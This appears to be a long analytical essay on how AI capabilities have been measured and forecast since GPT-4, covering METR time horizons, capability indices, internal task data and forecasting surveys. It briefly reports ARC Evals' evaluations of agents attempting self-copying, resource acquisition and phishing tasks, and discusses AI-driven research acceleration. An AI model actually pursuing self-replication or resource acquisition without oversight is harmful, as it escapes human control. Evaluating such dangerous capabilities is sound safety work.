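GPT-4 solved most of the easy problems, but it solved a smaller share of the medium ones than GPT-3.5 had of the easy ones. Lightman and colleagues tested their fine-tuned GPT-4 on mathematics exams newer than its pretraining data. With majority voting, it answered 80.0% of AP Calculus questions correctly but only 32.8% of those from the AMC contests, which require more ingenuity and less knowledge.

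A long task can be difficult even when each step is easy, if the model makes occasional mistakes and does not notice them. Small chances of error add up, as they do in answers of many tokens. At 95% accuracy per step, a model completes a fifty-step task only 8% of the time.

To test models on longer tasks, researchers turned them into agents by connecting them to a program, often called a scaffold, that prompts the model for a plan, carries out its commands and returns the results. In 2023 ARC Evals, then a team at the Alignment Research Center, built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It gave them twelve tasks related to whether an AI system could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles without human help. These ranged from finding a password among a computer's files to carrying out a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks,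 though they made some progress on the others.

The team noted that better scaffolds or fine-tuning might have improved the results, so its tests could not show the limit of what the models could do. But the models' failures are consistent with other experience from that year. The UK government paper describes agents that got stuck in loops or failed at a crucial step and could not correct themselves.

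ARC Evals later became an independent organisation, METR, and developed a way to express such results as a length of time. Skilled people first do each task, which gives its length $t$. The model then attempts all the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since $p = 0.5$ when $t = h$. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4 a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes. If $\beta$ were 1, a value chosen only for simplicity, GPT-4 would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 52 seconds, 20% of those that take 14 minutes and about 6% of those that take an hour.

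The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works on it. Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software or research on a computer, and the figure could be quite different for other kinds of work. METR calculated the 3.5-minute figure years after GPT-4's release, using tasks and scaffolds that did not exist in 2023.

A horizon of 3.5 minutes is consistent with GPT-4 passing the bar examination. The multiple-choice part has 200 questions in six hours, or less than two minutes each, so GPT-4 had to succeed at many short tasks, and an error in one did not affect the next. The essays take a person about half an hour each, but GPT-4 still wrote passable ones. Text of that length was familiar from its training, and it didn't have to run anything, read an error message and recover, as it often did on METR's tasks.

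## Measurements of progress since 2023

In October 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was about three and a half minutes, the UK government's discussion paper predicted that AI would keep improving rapidly for several more years. It attributed this to compute, data and better algorithms, and forecast that money and data would limit progress after 2030. Progress has been rapid, as forecast, but much of it came from a kind of training that the paper had treated as an inexpensive addition. People still dispute how far these gains carry over to ordinary work.

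### The 2023 argument in numbers

According to the paper, training compute had grown 55 million-fold in ten years, or nearly sixfold a year. Better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given result each year. Multiplied together, these give a twelvefold increase a year. By the formula that fits the GPT-3 family, a twelvefold increase lowers the loss by about 11%. The amount of training data was growing by more than 50% a year.

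Growth at these rates becomes very expensive. The most capable models of 2023 cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, and the paper warned that keeping up the pace past 2030 would mean spending hundreds of billions on a single training run. Going from £50 million to £200 billion in seven years, for example, means more than tripling the budget every year. Growth of 50% a year would multiply the training data by 17 over the same period, and according to the paper, the internet probably could not readily supply enough of good quality.

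According to the paper, a shortage of one input was unlikely to stop progress, because the others could make up for it. Its claims can be tested before 2030, except those about limits.

### The Capabilities Index after GPT-4

GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and held the record for about a year. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

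The record rose by 24 points between March 2023 and August 2025, or about 10 a year. GPT-4 held it for the first year, and nearly all of the rise came after that, at about 17 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra the rate was about 15. On this measure, progress sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives similar rates, with Epoch AI's own figure at 14 points a year since late 2024 and OpenAI's internal version of the index at 16.4 since August 2025.

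A single score does not show differences between subjects. When Lee calculated the index separately for mathematics and software engineering, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up again in late 2025. METR, the organisation behind the time horizon, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The calculation includes three models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi finds the acceleration convincing but grants that the public models alone could be read as showing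 a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate.

Anthropic's rate of progress can double without the record across all companies rising twice as fast. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was catching up with other companies, and unreleased models don't count towards the public record.

### Three doubling times for one trend

METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon rose as follows. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

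| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes (3 to 10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

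The last figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The others come from METR (2026), which published them in January. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January values are slightly out of date.

People quote doubling times of seven months, four months and 89 days for this trend. All three can come from METR's data, depending on which models one includes. The January update, which also introduced a larger set of tasks, gives these results:

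| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks | 5.3 hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

The last column extends each trend from Opus 4.5's horizon, and shows how much the choice matters. A line through all the models since 2019 averages a slow early period with a faster later one. A line that starts in 2024 has fewer models to go on, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. The figure of about four months matches the middle row. (Press reports sometimes attribute it to METR's original plot of March 2025, but that showed seven months.)

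The set of tasks also affects the slope. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early values and raising the later ones made the line steeper, although the models had not changed. METR kept its old estimates for pre-2023 models, so the first row is the same for both sets.

The Capabilities Index supports the middle figure. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability. At 15 points a year, the time horizon would double three times a year, or once every four months. The two measures are not fully independent, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

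Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. He found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere rose almost linearly with that logarithm. A tenfold increase from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the jump from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the 89-day figure may exaggerate how fast ability was growing in 2024.

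### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Finding the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires tasks that the model fails, and METR's suite had few that the newest models could not do.

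Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. If a model succeeded on half of 31 tasks, each about as long as its true horizon, the standard error of its success rate would be $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 31} \approx 0.09$, so the true rate could easily be 32% or 68%. If $\beta$ is 1 in METR's curve, an error of that size would halve or double the estimated horizon.

The human times are uncertain as well. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

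The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. If all human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. If the factor grew with task length, the doubling time would change. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

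METR's newest results avoid some of these problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

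### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

The 2023 paper predicted that models would keep improving because companies could afford to keep adding compute and data, and scaling laws linked increases in both to lower loss and usually to better performance.

Reasoning models have made scaling laws less useful for forecasting what a model can do. Scaling laws predict a model's error on ordinary text, so they do not predict the large gains in competition mathematics that a model can make when reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

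The time horizons fit this account. GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought, had a horizon of five minutes. The reasoning model o3, released eleven months later, had a horizon of two hours. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two models may also differ in their pretraining.

Long reasoning also adds to the computing needed for every answer, whereas pretraining requires a great deal of computing only once. The preview of o3, for example, needed far more computing for the higher of its two ARC-AGI scores.

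Pretraining has continued to improve. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in November 2026 of how its pretraining perplexity had fallen over time, and proposed using such records to measure the pace of progress. The scaling law may hold as well as ever, but forecasts based only on pretraining loss would leave out what reinforcement learning adds.

The UK paper said that improvements after pretraining, such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning data, could raise ability considerably. It said these "do not require significant computational resources", so many groups could use them. That description fits those techniques better than it fits long reasoning or large-scale reinforcement learning.

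The switch to reinforcement learning could also make the fast growth since 2024 temporary. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can scale it up tenfold and add only 9% to the total. Once it uses half, another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute. Outsiders don't know the current share at the leading companies, so they can't tell how close that point is. So far, neither the Capabilities Index nor METR's findings at Anthropic show signs of a slowdown.

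### Compute, money, data and algorithms

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed recent examination of what drives progress at one company. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, because Anthropic's compute use was growing no faster than before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these could have started the acceleration, but they could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of its own models in research.

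If that is right, the models themselves now contribute to algorithmic progress. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in inputs such as spending probably accounts for much of the speed-up, but do not settle how much AI contributed.

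METR also looked for limits, and saw no evidence that algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the following 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information. Such an assessment would count a shortage of chips or electricity as a shortage of compute. In 2023 the UK paper cited reports that the chip maker TSMC was expanding production, and its warning about the years after 2030 mentioned neither chips nor electricity.

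The concern in 2023 was that developers would run out of good writing on the internet to train models on. Reinforcement learning eases this problem because the model produces its own attempts at problems that the developer supplies and whose answers can be checked. It helps mainly in subjects with many such problems, which may be one reason models have improved so much at mathematics and programming.

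Companies now also spend heavily on running models to do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. This was 62% more than in September. The top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. At the median rate, a researcher would use $600,000 worth in a year of 250 working days. Growth of 62% a month would increase this more than 300-fold in a year, so it can't continue for long.

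Falling costs offset some of this. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, for less than a third of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cut its standard prices by 20%, which accounts for only a small part of the saving. The 2023 paper estimated that algorithms halved compute requirements about once a year, and these two models are less than three months apart. But the saving is in price rather than compute, and one benchmark chosen by the seller can't establish a general rate.

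### OpenAI's own research tasks

The strongest doubts about the upward curves come from companies' records of the real work their staff give to AI agents. OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person and whether the agent completed it on its own. By these estimates, its agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours.

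Naam had read OpenAI's earlier figures, which ended in July, as flat, but the success rate doubled in seven months. In November he made a different argument, based on the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He puts this at about 9 minutes for Google's internal work and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure allows for failures the model did not cause, such as impossible requests. On METR's tasks, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours. Naam also finds that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

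OpenAI's success rates can reconcile the doubling with Naam's slow growth. METR's curve can be written in terms of the odds of success:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Two success rates are enough to find $\beta$ and the 50% horizon $h$. In October the odds were $0.46/0.54 \approx 0.85$ on the shorter tasks and $0.35/0.65 \approx 0.54$ on tasks twice as long. Doubling the length divided the odds by 1.58, so $\beta \approx 0.66$. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives:

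| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents had become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. This calculation is rough because it estimates performance on 16-minute tasks from results on tasks of at least two hours. The close match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because he adjusted the data first.

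METR found, by contrast, that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar on its own tasks. A likely reason is that these tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a company, even a short task may depend on something nobody told the agent. METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

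METR's human times also come from people who are new to the task. An expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as two hours long may take them only 12 minutes. Naam accepts this, but puts the gap between the benchmark trend and the real 80% horizon at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. If the real horizon doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. The delay would be longer if the gap is still growing, as Naam believes.

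Another reply to Naam, which OpenAI's data can't rule out, is that people give agents harder work as the agents improve, so a steady success rate may hide progress. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, so a change in the mix of tasks could move the average in either direction.

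The 50% reliability figure is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

### Finished work and judgement

Anthropic's staff estimated, in informal polls and interviews, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up was only twofold. Both could be right if the model speeds up only part of the work. If a share $f$ of the work becomes 12 times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

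$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12}$$

which equals 2 when $f$ is about 55%. People may also overestimate how much a tool helps them. Either way, a large gain on some tasks became a much smaller gain in finished results.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, met the standard it sets for its employees. The sample is narrow because the tasks come from one organisation, but Epoch AI had no obvious reason to choose tasks that would make its own index look uninformative.

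METR's November update found the same weakness in tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

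The tests behind the rising scores have faults as well. OpenAI found faults in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI published reviews of common benchmarks in November 2026 that, according to thezvi, found severe problems in some. Combining many benchmarks into an index reduces the effect of faults in any one of them, but not of a fault that many share, such as a preference for questions with short answers that a computer can check.

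### Higher scores and unfamiliar tasks

None of these trends directly measures performance on unfamiliar tasks. Developers train their models intensively on programming and mathematics, which also make up much of the Capabilities Index and nearly all of METR's older suite. A longer time horizon is good evidence that models have become more capable at those kinds of work. Rising scores on ARC-AGI-3's interactive games are better evidence that models can learn something new, but developers could train them on similar games.

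Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested models on a task that developers have little reason to train them for. They gave models a long row of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, whereas a person with a pencil can count a row of any length.

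Counting capacity has grown much more slowly than benchmark scores. Between the oldest and newest groups of models, median counting capacity rose 1.6-fold, while the amount of text models accept rose about 80-fold. In 77 models that can work with or without a chain of thought, turning reasoning on increased token use by a median factor of 224, but the median change in counting capacity was zero.

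According to Dai and Fan, a chain of thought helps when a model can write down an intermediate result and find its place again. In a row of identical items, a note such as "40 so far" doesn't show where the model stopped. When the researchers instead asked models to track moving objects, reasoning improved performance severalfold. Passing the problem to a program would not always help. Two models that had to copy the row exactly into a tool made mistakes after a few hundred items.

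The choice of symbols also affected performance, much as the number base had affected GPT-4's. One leading model counted 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). A general counting procedure would work equally well with both.

Counting identical letters has little practical value, and a model could be excellent at research without being able to do it. But among the public benchmarks that Dai and Fan compared, only METR's time horizon still correlated with counting capacity after they controlled for general capability. They suggest that both may depend on keeping a running summary of everything that has happened so far. If so, slow progress in counting could be a warning that models will struggle with very long tasks. This is a hypothesis, and they have not tested whether improving one improves the other.

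## Forecasts and expert surveys

Some people recorded forecasts of these trends early enough for others to check, beginning with a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021.

### Steinhardt's contest

Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the best published score on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The others tested recognition of actions in videos and classification of images that someone has subtly altered to mislead the model. The first results, in per cent, were these:

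| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Video recognition | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Altered images | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%.

The MATH result was partly due to lucky timing. Google published Minerva on 30 June, the last day that counted. Until then the record was 6.9%, well below the forecast of 12.7%. But the forecasters had expected 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025, so Minerva's score came about three years earlier than they predicted.

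The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was about $20 per question. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast, so the better-paid forecasters had been too cautious as well.

### Forecasts for June 2023

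In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. For MATH, they were:

| Percentile | 10th | 33rd | 50th | 80th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 55 | 66 | 73 | 84 | 90 |

Steinhardt thought there was a 33% chance that the record would be 66% or lower, and a 50% chance that it would be 73% or lower. The actual record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly more progress than there was. On MMLU, the result of 86.4% was at his 66th percentile, so there he had expected slightly less.

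Neither result surprised Steinhardt, but two results are too few to establish that a forecaster is well calibrated. Over many forecasts, a well-calibrated forecaster should see a tenth of results fall below the 10th percentile of their forecasts, a tenth above the 90th, and so on. Steinhardt had also given his reasons in advance. He named most of the improvements that mattered for MATH, but forgot that future models would be trained on more text as well as being larger.

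*AI forecasting two years in* compares Steinhardt's forecasts with two others that had resolved. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, made similar predictions to his and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside their range. In July 2022, their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, which Steinhardt called too low at the time.

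### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record. The MATH and MMLU questions were about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt could not compare the forecasts with results in 2023. He compared them with newer Metaculus forecasts for 2024 instead.

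If a forecast is sound, the result should have a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile. The Metaculus forecasts implied that the chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile was 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU. For the experts, the chances were 15% and 30%. Steinhardt concluded that the experts had probably been overconfident and the superforecasters too pessimistic about progress. He was only comparing older forecasts with newer ones, and the comparison would have misled him if the Metaculus crowd had been too optimistic.

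The results later supported him. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. On four AI questions, the two groups had given these probabilities, in per cent, to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
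| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The superforecasters and experts who underestimated AI progress had been too optimistic about green technology, so they did not have a general habit of doubting new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Carbon-capture machines also removed far less carbon dioxide from the air than either group expected.

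Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no good evidence that it beat the program either.

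### Cotra's review of the surprise

Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker who worked on AI, reviewed evidence that AI progress had surprised forecasters in a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Besides the contests, she used two surveys by the research project AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. The 2016 answers were fairly accurate overall, though progress was slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. In mid-2022, researchers expected that AI would need years before it could write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. According to Cotra, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months.

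She also quoted well-known researchers. Douglas Hofstadter had thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee that he and many others had been surprised. Such remarks are weaker evidence than recorded forecasts, because people who were not surprised have less reason to say so.

The review only partly explains why forecasters were surprised. The MATH paper reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms if that trend continued. This was largely right, since Minerva's gains came from training on mathematical text and voting among sampled answers as well as from size. But people misjudged how soon someone would make those improvements. Cotra also thought forecasters were underestimating how much companies would spend. Both groups in the tournament predicted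 that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

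| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and, for the latest survey, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts averages the respondents' probability curves, and each date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. (It first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey, and later corrections moved the date by a year.)

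ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over that period, the date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. For the 32 specific tasks included in both surveys, the average date moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of them it moved later.

The wording of a question affects forecasts even more than the events of that year did. The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years later than every task, although occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do all the tasks should be able to do all the occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several on particular jobs, such as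 surgeon, and thinking through these examples may have made respondents more cautious.

AI Impacts also asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was by given years, and the other half in which year it would reach given probabilities. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. The trend between surveys is more informative than any one date, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly the same. Even the first group's 34 years was less than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022.

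The response rate was 21% in 2016, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, who published the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That rules out some kinds of bias, but people with strong views about AI may still have been more willing to answer. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on.

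One of the 2023 forecasts already looks too slow. The respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems fit for today's top mathematics journals within 22 years. Three years later, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom had chosen, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal. However, it failed on most of the others, and a result that merits a paper in a high-level journal may not meet the standard of a top one.

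### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had become better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than AI Impacts' respondents did.

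| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | too fast |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too slow |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | too slow |
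| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too slow |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | too fast |

(The table includes o3's scores where Epoch AI gives them, although some people had answered before they were added.)

Epoch AI's reviewer was puzzled that SWE-bench Verified scores did not get closer to 90%, having assumed that only 5% to 10% of its problems were faulty. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and put the share at about 16%, so the forecasters may have judged the models' abilities correctly but underestimated how many problems were faulty.

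The revenue result is the most interesting, because revenue depends on whether people find the models useful. The starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year, but many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple.

People who expected machines to match humans before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected this later. In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was also almost unrelated to people's views on long-term risks. A good record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead therefore helps little in deciding whose forecast for 2040 to believe.

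Forecasts that overestimated AI progress have attracted less attention than those that underestimated it. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Within a year, Minerva had far exceeded the predictions of forecasters on another platform.

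### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question the same people repeatedly. Its members disagreed widely in 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous mathematics problems) by 2040, and another quarter gave it only a 30% chance.

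Some of the panel's figures are easy to misread. The institute described three scenarios for 2030, and, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* explains, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" one in 2030 as the closest match to reality. People reported this as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen. But an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the problem.

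The panel may have underestimated how soon AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares the two at predicting events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median forecasts for this of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that AI had probably drawn level.

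Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It argues that the benchmark is fundamentally flawed and that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's own work. It admits that its sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it also points to Metaculus, whose professional forecasters have beaten AI systems by a large margin in every quarterly competition.

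### Forecasts of general ability

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are hard to compare because people define it differently. These are some recent ones:

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
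| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first "general" AI, which passes harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 | None |
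| Scott Alexander, blogger | AI is intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | None |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's dates, and Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives Alexander's.

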